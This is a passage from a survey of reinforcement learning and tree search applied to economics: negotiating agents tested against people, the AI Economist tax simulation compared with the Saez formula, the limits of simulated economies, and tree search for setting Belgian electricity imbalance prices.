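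Training uses PSRO to build a population of policies, and each new policy learns with AlphaZero's combination of policy network, value network and tree search. A third network estimates the other player's values from the offers so far. During a negotiation, the agent also updates the probability that it is facing each policy in the population.

Some versions aim for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains. If the only possible deals are one with gains of 10 and 4 and another with gains of 7 and 6, the second is the Nash bargaining solution because its product is 42 and the first's is 40, although the first has the larger total.

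The team used matches between more than 100 trained agents to choose the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest. They added an agent that had learned by self-play with deep Q-learning and did not use search. In 547 games, 129 people negotiated with these agents for real money. Other participants played 483 games against each other.

| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Average of both |
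|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no search | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
| Competitive, first | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive, second | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |
| Two people | – | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The fair agent came closest to the joint result of two people, and the difference is within the margin of error. It did so partly by giving people the better share of the deal. The agent that did not search would have earned a user the most points, though its lead over the cooperative agent is also within the margin of error.

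The competitive agents earned the least, although the team had picked them for doing well against other agents. Hanabi programs likewise did worse when their partners were people instead of programs. Search did help against fixed program opponents, reaching high scores after far fewer games than Q-learning.

### The AI Economist

Tax design is a similar problem to auction design, because people change how much they work when taxes change. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated government and its taxpayers together. Four or ten agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Agents differ in how much they earn from a house. An agent's utility is

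(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's coins, L is the total work it has done, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their appeal. A game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Every year the government sets a tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

The government also learns, and it maximizes either the product of equality and productivity or an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. Training both together is unstable, because each change in taxes changes what the agents should do. Agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may also stop working. The team therefore phased in the cost of work first and taxes later. Early tax rates were mostly random, so that the agents learned to respond to many rates before the government began to optimize.

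Economists' standard formula for this problem, from Emmanuel Saez, calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. The learned taxes matched the formula in a simple economy that satisfies its assumptions, and outperformed it in the larger economy.

| Gain over the Saez formula | 4 agents | 10 agents |
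|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted towards low incomes | 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

For the comparison, the team used the elasticity that gave the formula its best result, about 3, while a standard estimate from the simulated incomes would have been 0.87. The two values differ largely because the formula assumes that people's choices don't affect each other. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the poorest agents.

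High-earning agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. With a rate of 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, for example, an agent pays 80 coins in tax if it earns 100 in each of two years, but 50 if it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other. The agents did not shift income this way under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income.

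An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), claimed a 16% gain in the trade-off between equality and productivity. In its tests with people recruited online, the learned taxes achieved about the same trade-off as the Saez formula, although they did better on the measure that favours low incomes. Much of the advantage in the simulation therefore did not carry over to people, even in a simple game.

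### Errors in simulated economies

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises two objections to the AI Economist's results. One is that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen measure of welfare. In Zheng and colleagues' own results, the Saez formula beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity. A better simulator would not settle which measure to use.

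The survey's other objection is that the simulated taxpayers can respond only in ways the designers allowed. They cannot move abroad, hide income or retire early, so a high tax rate may look less harmful than it would be. The 2021 paper warns against applying its conclusions to real economies, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse using its learned policies for policymaking. Zheng and colleagues also could not intuitively explain the learned tax schedules, which makes mistakes harder for economists to spot.

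Optimizing inside a simulator tends to amplify its errors. Suppose 100 tax schedules are equally good in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2%. The one that looks best will then appear about 5% better than average by chance. Coulom found a similar bias in Go, where the best-looking move was usually the luckiest. The AI Economist's training compares billions of designs, giving it many chances to find flaws that favour a particular tax. Testing the winning policy in the same simulator would not reveal these flaws, so researchers should also test it in one built on different assumptions.

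In *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues (2024) studied the price that the Belgian electricity grid operator charges companies for departing from their declared schedules. The price is final only after each 15-minute period, so the operator publishes an estimate every minute. Companies react to the estimate, which changes the final price. The researchers used tree search to choose which estimate to publish by simulating these reactions, with virtual batteries in place of the companies.

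The search made the published prices 20.4% more accurate than the current method when it had a perfect model of the grid. The improvement was 12.8% when it used a forecast of the grid's state and reactions were uncertain, so model errors removed more than a third of the gain. Both figures come from simulations based on Belgian data from 2023, and real companies may react differently from the simulated batteries.
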